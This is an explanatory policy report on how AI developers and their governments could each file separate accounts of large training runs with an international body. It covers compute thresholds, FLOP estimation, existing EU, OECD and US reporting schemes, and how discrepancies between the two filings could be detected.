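# Dual-channel reporting of AI training runs by developers and states

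## What is dual-channel reporting, and what do AI developers and governments file today?

In dual-channel reporting, an AI developer and its government each report the same large training runs to an international body, which compares the two accounts. No such arrangement appears to exist for AI. Some developers already report to public authorities, and at least one draft treaty would have governments report to an international office, but each scheme has a single filer. The case for adding a second filer therefore rests mostly on reasoning and on experience from other fields, where two parties have long reported the same activity. The direct evidence from AI concerns what developers and governments file now, with whom, and what they leave out.

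### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

A developer is a company or other organisation that trains AI models. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers don't write these numbers themselves. They use a program that starts with roughly arbitrary values and adjusts them repeatedly, using a huge amount of text or other data, to improve the output. A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts the parameters. For a leading model, it uses thousands of specialised chips.

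Lawyers need a tighter definition of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt work towards superhuman AI. It defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This includes pre-training, the long first run that gives a model its general abilities, and post-training, which covers every later run on the same model. The broad definition is sensible because, if a rule covered only pre-training, a developer could shift computation into later runs and declare a small total.

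People usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can include a decimal point. Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²² is a one followed by twenty-two zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 990 trillion FLOP a second in a standard 16-bit number format, so sixteen of them at full speed would do roughly 10²² in a week. Real runs are slower, and Scher and colleagues assume half of full speed when they estimate what runs cost. Chips can also calculate in other number formats, so the draft treaty uses either the raw total or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Anyone without the developer's records has to estimate the figure.

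A reporting threshold is the amount of training computation above which someone must declare a run. Computation is used as a proxy for danger, and the people who propose such thresholds admit that it is a poor one. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits on what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, whereas computing operations are fairly easy to define and measure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier report by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, calls a restriction on large runs an imprecise way to reduce risk. Algorithms also improve over time, so the same amount of computation produces more capable models, and a threshold that nobody updates gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability.

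There is no settled threshold for reporting. The draft treaty requires reporting from 10²² FLOP. The European Union's AI Act requires notification from 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The chip numbers below scale up the sixteen-chip example and assume the chips run at full speed.

| Training computation | H100 chips needed to do it in a week | What applies above this level |
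|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | about 16 | Draft treaty: the state reports the run in advance and needs approval |
| 10²³ FLOP | about 160 | Draft treaty: ban on post-training runs. AI Act guidelines: a sign that the model is "general-purpose" |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | about 1,600 | Draft treaty: ban on all training runs |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 16,000 | AI Act: presumption of "systemic risk", and a duty to notify |

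Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft treaty would have prohibited that training run, but under the AI Act it falls below the threshold for the presumption and would not require notification on the basis of its computation alone.

A filing is a formal declaration about a training run, made by a developer or a state. In dual-channel reporting, the developer and the state each file separately with an international body on the same runs. In single-channel reporting, only one of them files.

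### When only the state files

Treaties bind states, so the obvious design for an international agreement is to have governments do the reporting. Article IV of the draft treaty that the institute published in November 2025 takes this approach. The treaty would set up a coalition led by the United States and China, with a Coalition Technical Body to supervise every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Each state that joins, called a Party, would have to report such runs to the Technical Body before they start, including those by "any entity within its jurisdiction". For example, the US government would report a run planned by a company in California.

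The report must contain all training code, all training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Technical Body staff may examine the code and data at the training site or through a secure channel, with their access supervised and logged. The Technical Body can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access. It also approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make during the run, and it must be notified of each one when it happens. Before training begins, inspectors for the United States and China must be physically present at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side can withhold approval or demand modifications. During training, the Technical Body may request intermediate copies of the model and may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

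Under a separate article on hardware, each state would hand over a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register would give location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Each state would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

Most of the proposed agreement goes far beyond reporting, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under it, the company does not report to the Technical Body in its own name. Its government submits the company's code, data and estimate as its own report, and Article IV does not prescribe how the government should obtain or check them. The government might send its own engineers to the data centre, or it might just pass on the company's figures. The latter would be a copied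 filing, meaning a state filing that repeats what the developer told the state and adds no new information.

Under the draft treaty, the Technical Body can check what states report through inspectors, the chip register, the parties' intelligence services and protected channels for whistleblowers. A Party that discovers a run above the thresholds, by whatever means, must report and halt it. The treaty thus relies on extensive inspection to make its single filing credible, and a milder agreement that kept the filing but dropped the inspectors would make the filing much harder to trust. A milder agreement is more likely to be signed, however, because the draft's inspection rules are strict enough that even its proponents worry about leaks of sensitive information.

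### When only the developer files

The European Union already legally requires some developers to file. The AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, places extra obligations on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative computation has such abilities. The model's provider, which is the company that develops it (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The provider must do so without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk or it becomes known that it will, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the Commission's *Article 52* page.

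Because the duty also covers models that *will* meet the condition, the two weeks can begin before the training run does. A developer can foresee that its model will meet it because training on this scale "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The notification must include the estimated amount of computation and the method behind the estimate, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

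A provider may argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission may also designate a model that no provider has reported, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. The threshold may change, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as under review.

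The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, or on their way there, not to training runs as such. A large experimental run whose model never leaves the laboratory would seem to fall outside the Act, although the Commission reads "the market" broadly enough to include some internal uses that affect customers or people in the EU. The Act also treats adaptation more lightly. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation, whereas the draft treaty would require reports of every post-training run above 10²² FLOP.

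The Commission can check what a developer tells it. It has been able to enforce these obligations with fines since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must include a warning that incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can bring a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. On Mondaq's description, neither set was about the computation figures in a notification, so the Commission is not yet publicly known to have challenged a developer's count.

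Governments file nothing under Article 52. This applies to France and Germany when a company on their soil trains a large model, and to the United States and China when their companies sell into the EU. If a national regulator needs information from a provider for its own supervision, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to request it. The information therefore goes from the developer to the AI Office and then to the national regulator, the reverse of the route in the draft treaty. Of the arrangements now in force, this one comes closest to a developer's filing with an international body, though the Commission may not count as one, since it governs a single market with its own courts and few international organisations have similar powers.

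The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris, fits the description better, but it receives much less information. The G7, a group of seven large economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023, and since February 2025 companies have been able to send the OECD a voluntary report on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first reporting cycle. The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects including risk evaluation, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content. By late November 2025 the OECD had received 24 reports, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States.

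The Hiroshima reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined company policy with material on particular models, and one focused on models. As Bogen and colleagues describe them, the seven sections cover practices and policies and contain no register of training runs. The reports therefore give no count that could be checked against a government's count of large runs.

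The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* records that participants in the Hiroshima process strongly objected to any ranking of their reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This hints at how developers feel about comparison, though they might object less, or much more, to having a company's account checked against its government's. The revised framework that the OECD (2026) announced in May streamlines the process with smaller companies in mind and invites annual updates. Participation remains voluntary, and the OECD adds that it does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

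### What American developers report, and to whom

Many of the companies at the frontier are American, and the US federal government now asks them to report little. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers above a computation threshold to report to the federal government, but President Trump has since revoked it. Even while the order was in force, no international body received copies of the reports.

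The current federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register in June 2026. It does not require developers to report training runs. It directs several departments to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", and can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered based on its skill in cyber operations on a classified benchmark, regardless of the computation used to train it. The order also states that the section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

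Outsiders cannot easily tell what the framework calls for. A White House official told Semafor that the departments had finished it on schedule by 1 August, but the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the text (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before they attended a briefing that week.

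Individual American states impose other duties. New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes in its comment on the June order, and a draft bill in Congress would temporarily displace certain state AI laws. These state laws do not create a second channel for an international body, because "the state" in dual-channel reporting means the national government, which answers for all of the country's training runs.

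On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the accord has four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. An internal team should check these controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee all of this and receive reports from the other layers. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple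 AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, which also lists Microsoft's chief executive among those who attended without signing.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies again on 3 December 2026 and set dates. According to CNA, which relays a White House statement, each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

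Every report in this scheme ends up inside the company. That may be good practice, and the external auditor adds something, but a board committee and a government read reports for different reasons and have different powers to act on them. Directors, including independent ones, have duties to the company. They can order a fault fixed or replace a manager, but they have no evident reason to tell any government, including their own, that a training run was twice the size the company had declared. A government can compel answers and, if the law provides for it, punish false ones. It can also pass what it learns to an international body, which a board committee has no mandate to do under the accord.

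The accord might still help indirectly, because an auditor who had examined a company's computing records would hold the kind of evidence a government needs for its own filing. But the auditor's task under the accord is to judge whether safety controls work, which is different from counting FLOP. Neither the accord, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, nor the December milestones provide for giving the findings to the state.

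### Two filings on the same run

No AI law or treaty in force appears to have a developer and its government file separately with an international body on the same training runs. No detailed published proposal for this has come to light either, though the literature on AI verification is young and scattered, and one may well exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) seems to come closest. It proposes that organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power, such as AI companies and cloud providers, confidentially declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. Where a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, both would have something to declare about the same machines, which provides a kind of cross-check. However, both are companies, one is the other's customer, and the state files nothing in the passages that describe these declarations.

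Any description of a true dual-channel scheme is therefore hypothetical. In the simplest version, the developer and the government each send the international body a filing on every run above the threshold, without having seen the other's. The body then compares the two. Suppose the developer declares a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the government declares 4 × 10²⁵ for the same site and months. This is a discrepancy, a difference between two filings in a reported value or in whether a run appears at all. Matching the two sets of filings and explaining their differences is called reconciliation. In this example, the developer may have lied, or the two may have counted in different number formats.

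Comparing the two filings is a useful check only if the government's filing is independent, meaning that it rests on evidence the other filer did not supply. Scher and colleagues, whose proposal requires governments to find hidden chips, list possible sources of such evidence: supply-chain records, power consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. A government that uses none of these and asks the company for its numbers will produce a copied filing, which matches the company's whether or not the company told the truth. Comparison also cannot detect a coordinated false filing, in which the developer and the state have agreed to give the same false account.

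*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. A single filing gives an inspector a decent start on the first task, since it names a run to examine. It is almost no help with the second, because a run that the only filer left out does not appear in it. The second channel is meant to solve this problem.

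This gap is acute when only developers file, because the developer's own estimate determines whether it has to file. A company that estimates its model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls below the EU presumption and has nothing to notify on that ground. If the true figure was 1.5 × 10²⁵, the Commission can designate the model once it "becomes aware" of it, but Article 52 does not require any government to alert the Commission by submitting its own figure.

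If only states file, a training run can go unreported because the government leaves it out. Officials may not know about the run, if the company did not tell them and they did not look. They may also know about it and withhold it. Shielding is when a government omits, delays or softens information to protect a developer it favours, and a government that regards its leading AI company as a national asset has a clear motive to do so. In either case, the international body receives filings with one run missing and, without another account to compare them with, cannot tell that they are incomplete.

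## How could the two filings be made comparable?

A developer and a government can both report honestly and still disagree because they counted different things. To avoid this, they need the same definition of a run, a way to match entries across the two filings, and counting methods with roughly known errors. The closest things to such rules are the European Commission's guidance to developers under the AI Act and a handful of studies on how to count training computation and check the count. Most of what can be said about the state's filing has to be inferred from these sources.

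### What counts as one run

Developers rarely produce a large model in one continuous run. They pre-train it, try out variants, abandon some, train the others further and sometimes merge two of them. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) treat all of this as work on one model. They count compute from the start of the large pre-training run and add compute from anything the provider does to the model afterwards to the same total. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate, lower limit for post-training in their draft treaty. They intend this limit for further work on models that predate the treaty, many of which would already be over the main limit. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

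A running total of training compute suits a regulator that wants to know how capable a model might be, but a government can't easily check one. Officials who watch a data centre can see several weeks of heavy use but can't tell which model it was for. A better unit for comparison would be a single phase of training, with a start date, an end date, a list of sites and a pointer to the earlier phase whose parameters it continued from. The international body could add phases together to get the Commission's total, whereas it couldn't recover the phases from a total alone. The threshold would have to apply to the sum, or a developer could avoid it by splitting a large run into phases that each fall below it.

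Both filers also need the same threshold. The survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight verification proposals, four of which set no threshold. Besides the draft treaty, two proposals set a level at which licensing or monitoring starts, and in both it is 10²⁵ FLOP.

The sharpest disagreement is over which computation to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for counting nearly all the computation a developer uses on a project, because developers could use any exemption to hide computation. It cites DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct cost below $6 million, excluding the stronger model that had helped to teach it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research service, would count only computation that changes the final model's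 parameters or depends directly on their current state. It treats abandoned experiments as contributions to the field in general. The Commission mostly agrees with this study but is stricter about synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model generates for use in training.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned branches, failed experiments | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out | Count |
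| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the final one | Leave out | Leave out | Count, unless it was free and open |
| Training done only to reduce risks to society | Count if it changes parameters | Count | May leave out, with a justification |

The broad count has a practical advantage for dual-channel reporting. Chips draw power whether an experiment succeeds or fails, so a government's evidence will include abandoned work regardless of the rules. The developer could therefore file a gross figure and list its deductions underneath, much like the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues propose. The body would compare the government's figure with the gross figure and apply the threshold to the net figure.

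### Matching one entry to another

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers in which developers enter their models before release. A model's name identifies very little. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models when it was published, and by 2024 at least fifty could go by that name. The paper therefore proposes giving every version a unique name within its family and recording the company's registration number. A new version would need a complete entry only if it exceeded the family's previous maximum by, say, 20% in size, computation or training data, or came out some years later.

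The 20% rule reduces paperwork in a register of products, but it would make a comparison of runs unreliable. If a developer trained a successor 15% larger than its last model, it would enter only a name, while the government would see and report a full-sized run. Every run above the threshold therefore needs its own entry. Its identifier could combine the company's registration number, the site's number in a chip register like the one in the draft treaty, and a serial number. Public names would not work as identifiers, since developers often choose them long after training begins.

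If the body issues an identifier only when a developer asks for one, a run that the developer conceals never gets one, and concealed runs are the main reason for having a second filing. The government must therefore be able to open an entry by itself, with only a site and approximate dates, and the body must use those details to pair entries that it can't match by identifier.

### Two estimates of the same run

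The first standard estimate comes from the model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is six operations per parameter per token. This formula is crude but works well for ordinary pre-training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

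The formula gives the wrong result if a filer enters the wrong number of parameters or tokens. Many models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parameters are active for each token, and the formula should use only those. If a tenth of a model's parameters are active, a filer who entered the full count would report ten times too much computation. Filers can also report too little by ignoring repeated data. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion training tokens in total. A filer who entered only the size of the dataset would report a figure 164 times too low. Very long input texts also add computation that the formula leaves out.

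Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because developers now rely on it to improve reasoning. Typically, the model generates several answers to a problem, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers likelier. Suppose the model generates ten answers and the developer trains it on one. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so each token used for training requires 26 operations per parameter (ten times two, plus six), more than four times what the formula gives. A developer could leave out the generation in good faith. Erben and colleagues say they have limited insight into how such training works in practice, though they note that it took up a significant part of DeepSeek's computation.

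The second estimate comes from the hardware:

training computation = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. A major advantage of this method is that it counts everything that keeps the chips busy, including reinforcement learning, rejected answers and restarts after a crash.

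Counting everything the chips do is a weakness when the rules exclude some of that work. If a developer abandons a run halfway and starts again, its chips do one and a half times the work that the first formula shows for the finished model, and the hardware total cannot separate the two parts. The total also includes work the chips do for customers between training jobs. It omits computation on someone else's machines, such as paid queries to another company's model. Peak speed also depends on the number format. A chip typically runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so a filer who assumes the wrong format is off by a factor of two.

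The two methods agree reasonably well when developers publish enough to try both. Erben and colleagues report a typical difference of a factor of 1.4 across 23 models, and differences of up to a factor of two in earlier work that had to guess some inputs. The European Commission lets developers use either method, or any other, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must give the figure to two significant digits and document their assumptions. The Commission chose this margin for developers' own estimates, some of which are made before training ends, and not for comparing two parties' figures. If both parties had the same allowance, one could estimate low and the other high, so two acceptable estimates of the same run could differ by a factor of almost 1.9.

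### A worked example

In an invented example, the developer declares a run with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 3 × 10¹³ tokens, and the first formula gives 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government counts 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in use for 50 days. At full speed they would do 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The government assumes 40% utilisation and files 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth more than the developer's figure.

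The government doesn't know that utilisation was 40%. At 30% the total would be 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% it would be 1.08 × 10²⁶. If the reporting threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in the revoked US order of 2023, it falls within the government's range. The developer has concluded that it need not report the run, a cautious government concludes that it should, and the body finds the run in only one filing. Both parties are honest, and even if the true total were 30% above the developer's figure, it would be about 9.4 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold.

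One remedy is to set the reporting threshold well below the level at which substantive rules apply. If those rules start at 10²⁶ operations, both parties could be required to file from 5 × 10²⁵, and in this example both would. Some runs near the lower threshold would still appear in only one filing, but that would matter little because the substantive rules wouldn't apply to them.

Another way is to compare chips and days before comparing FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have developers estimate their computation by both methods. If the developer in the example did so, it would also report 50,000 chips and 50 days, which the body could compare directly with the government's count without assuming anything about utilisation. The body would then apply one published range of utilisation to every government's figures, so that differences between countries' guesses about utilisation were not mistaken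 for differences between runs.

The government should not ask the developer for the missing utilisation figure. If the developer said 33.3%, the government would calculate 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exactly what the developer filed. The chips and the days would still be independent evidence, but the exact match in totals would come from using the developer's own utilisation figure. Erben and colleagues also suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, a type of average that leans towards the lower one. That is reasonable within a developer's own filing, but averaging the developer's figure with the government's would erase the difference that the body is supposed to examine.

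### What a government could know for itself

The government in the example needs to get its figures of 50,000 chips and 50 days from a source other than the developer. It can fill in some fields this way, but for others it can only copy the developer's figures.

| Field | Developer's evidence | Evidence open to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Company and site | Its own records | Company register, data-centre permits, satellite images |
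| Number and type of chips | Purchase records | Import declarations, chip sellers' records, a count by inspectors |
| Start and end dates | Job logs | Electricity readings, cloud-provider bills |
| Utilisation | Job logs | A range based on other runs |
| Number format | Training code | None |
| Parameters and tokens | Training code and data | None, unless the developer publishes them |
| Total FLOP | Either formula | A range, from the hardware formula |

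Chips are probably the best starting point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make them and inspectors can count them on site. In most countries, customs records would show large shipments, but a country that makes its own chips would need sellers' records instead. Building and grid-connection permits would show the location and rough size of a large site a year or more before anyone trained on it. These uses of customs and permit records are inferred from what such records normally contain, and no government is known to have tested them against a real training run.

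Electricity use shows when the chips were working. If each chip in the example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 70 megawatts, and a grid operator would notice when that load started and stopped. Electricity use doesn't show whether the chips were training a model, because a cluster that answers customers' questions all day also uses a lot of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates telling activities apart by power consumption as difficult when a state is trying to hide them.

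Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can help establish what they were used for. It already keeps records for billing and performance. Erben and colleagues write that a customer using tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks is very likely training something large. The records give an upper limit on the size of the run and a fairly good idea of its dates. They are much weaker evidence if the cloud provider and the developer belong to the same group, because they then come from the party under scrutiny. A determined developer could also spread its work over several providers.

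All of these measures are limited when a developer trains outside its own country, because its home government cannot read the meter or inspect the building. This may well happen, as about three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. It would be sensible for the host country to file on the site and the home country to file what it knows about the company, though this would add a third filing.

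Parameters and tokens are the clearest examples of fields a government can only copy from the developer. Once the model is in use, the government could check the figures roughly. Performance improves fairly predictably with training computation, so Erben and colleagues suggest using test scores to estimate the likely amount of computation, though better algorithms make that relationship less reliable every year. The state's form should probably omit these fields, since a copied number adds nothing to the comparison and puts a trade secret in one more place.

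### Single runs or national totals

A single figure for the whole country would be too coarse to show individual runs, though a government might prefer it because it would be less work and reveal less about individual companies. Suppose a country has two million chips like those in the example. Together they could supply about 17.5 billion chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), and the example run used 60 million, a third of one per cent. A government whose estimate of national use was wrong by 1% could miss nearly three runs of that size.

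Totals work better for a single site. A site with 50,000 chips has about 109 million chip-hours available in a quarter, and the same run would use more than half of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a form of this called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes adding power meters and similar sensors to test whether the declared uses add up to the computing the site must have done. The technique still has unsolved problems, including how to predict a given job's power use.

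Site totals also match what a government can observe, which is how busy a building was. The government could therefore report the chip-hours used at each large site each quarter, plus every run it has evidence of. The threshold for a large site would need to be fairly low, because developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. Ten sites with 5,000 chips each could together complete the work in the example.

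A national figure is still useful as a count of chips. If import and sales records show 2 million chips and the declared sites hold 1.8 million, 200,000 are unaccounted for, which is enough for four such runs at once.

### When to file, and who sees what

A developer's knowledge of a run improves as the run approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, the final computation figure is very uncertain during infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months ahead, and known at completion, typically two to six months after the start. They recommend notification when the developer commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training. By then the estimate is good and the developer has not yet used most of the computation. McKernon and colleagues prefer notification just before public release, because early information is unreliable and many models never reach the public. That would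 be too late for a scheme about training runs, and it would miss every model that a company keeps for its own use.

A government learns about a run in a different order. Before training, it may know that a site has 50,000 chips and a large grid connection, but not what they are for. The first pair of filings could therefore contain the developer's forecast and the government's statement of capacity, and the body could check only whether the site was big enough for the plan. During a run of several months, both could file for the same calendar quarter so that their figures covered the same weeks. The European Commission already expects developers whose forecast falls below its threshold to monitor their actual compute use in case they cross it. The two accounts can be properly compared only in the last filing, perhaps two months after the run ends, once electricity and cloud bills have come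 in.

Neither party should see the other's filing before submitting its own. A government that has read the developer's figure may unintentionally adjust its own estimate to match, for example by assuming 33% utilisation instead of 40%. A developer that has read the government's filing would learn which evidence the government has, and could shape a false filing to fit it. Once both have filed, each will need to see at least the points where the filings differ to explain them.

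Sealed filings are hard to arrange when domestic law requires the developer to report to its own government, because officials will already have the developer's numbers. The government could still deposit its independent figures with the international body before it opens the developer's report, and add any corrections afterwards as a separate, dated entry. It could also mark each field as measured by officials, obtained from a third party, or copied from the developer. The body would have to trust the government to label fields honestly, but labelling takes little work and would let the body set copied fields aside before comparing the filings.

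## What do agreement and disagreement between the filings show?

After the international body has set aside copied fields and paired the entries it can, it has to decide what the result proves. There are no real filings to learn from, so most of the answer comes from probability. The best practical test of this reasoning comes from census-taking, where statisticians have compared two lists of the same people for decades.

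### The four cases

| Who reports the run | What this supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The run took place, and the two accounts are consistent | The state copied the developer, both made the same mistake, or they agreed on a false account |
| Only the developer | The state's evidence has a gap | The state put the run below the threshold, assigned it to another site or quarter, or withheld it |
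| Only the state | The developer may have concealed a run | Officials mistook other heavy computing for training, or the run fell just below the threshold |
| Neither | Very little | There was no run, both missed it, or both hid it |

Two filings can match and both be wrong. If both parties file 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could still be 8 × 10²⁵, perhaps because both assumed the wrong number format. A mismatch is more conclusive, because if the figures differ by more than honest estimation can explain, at least one is wrong. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes a similar point about treaties in which states declare their activities. An inspector can expose a breach by finding a single discrepancy with the declaration, whereas it is very hard for a state to prove that its declaration is complete.

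A mismatch between the two filings doesn't show which party is wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using reporting duties to attribute blame. A host government should normally notice a violation on its territory sooner than an international inspector would. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the company, and if it doesn't, suspicion falls on the government as well. This works only if the government could have seen the run, which depends on the evidence it collects.

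Runs that only the developer reports are probably the least alarming mismatches, since a government gains little by hiding something the developer declares openly. More likely, officials missed the run or underestimated its size. These entries are still useful because they show how much the government misses. If officials overlook 10 of 40 runs that nobody tried to hide, they will probably miss a larger share of concealed runs.

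A run that only the state reports looks much more serious, but the body should investigate before accusing anyone, because the entry may be a false positive. Suppose a country has 50 large sites used only to answer customers' questions, and officials mistake 4% of them for training sites. That produces two false entries. If the officials also find one run that a developer did conceal, only one of the three state-only entries is a hidden run.

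When neither party reports a run, the body has no entry to examine. It can only judge how likely such omissions are.

### Why the check depends on independence

Suppose a developer and a state each fail to report one run in ten. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss a given run is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the state copies the developer's filing, it misses the same 10% of runs, so the second filing reveals none of them. Harack and colleagues do the same calculation for verification methods in general: a violator with a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both, provided the checks are fully independent.

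Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between copying and independence. What matters is how often the state misses a run *that the developer has left out*:

chance both miss = chance the developer leaves it out × chance the state then misses it

If developers leave out 10% of runs and the state misses half of those, both filings omit 5% of all runs. This could easily happen even if officials never look at the developer's filing, because a developer that wants to conceal a run will also try to avoid leaving the evidence officials collect, for example by spreading the work over small sites or renting chips through another company. The state's overall record would then make its filing look more reliable than it is, because most of the runs in that record were never hidden.

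The body could measure this directly by having a few developers try to hide harmless runs from their own governments while telling the body about them in confidence. It would then count how many the governments found. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls for similar exercises, in which people playing the violator try to evade the rules. Nobody seems to have run one for a pair of filings.

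### How large a difference should count as suspicious?

Two honest estimates of the same run will rarely be identical, so the body needs a rule for deciding which differences to investigate. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of the ratio between the two figures:

log ratio = ln(state's estimate / developer's estimate)

The log ratio is zero when the two estimates are equal. It is +0.69 when the state's figure is twice the developer's and −0.69 when it is half, so over- and underestimates by the same factor have the same magnitude.

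The spread of the log ratio depends on the errors in both estimates. Statisticians measure an error's typical size by its standard deviation. On this scale, a standard deviation of 0.15 means that about two-thirds of estimates fall within roughly 15% of the truth. The variance is the standard deviation squared, and the covariance measures how far the two errors rise and fall together:

variance of the log ratio = developer's variance + state's variance − 2 × covariance

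Suppose both errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and are independent, so their covariance is zero. The variance of the log ratio is then 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045, and its standard deviation is about 0.21. If the errors are normally distributed, 95% of honest pairs have a log ratio within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or about 0.42 either way, which means the larger figure is at most about 1.5 times the smaller. A body that investigates every pair outside this range will flag 5% of honest pairs.

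The rule lets a lot through. If a run used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer files 6 × 10²⁵, it has understated the run by a third. The state's estimate will be 1.5 times the developer's on average, which is just inside the range, so the false filing passes slightly more often than it fails. Meanwhile, 200 honest pairs produce about 10 false alarms. Changing the rule improves one of these numbers at the expense of the other:

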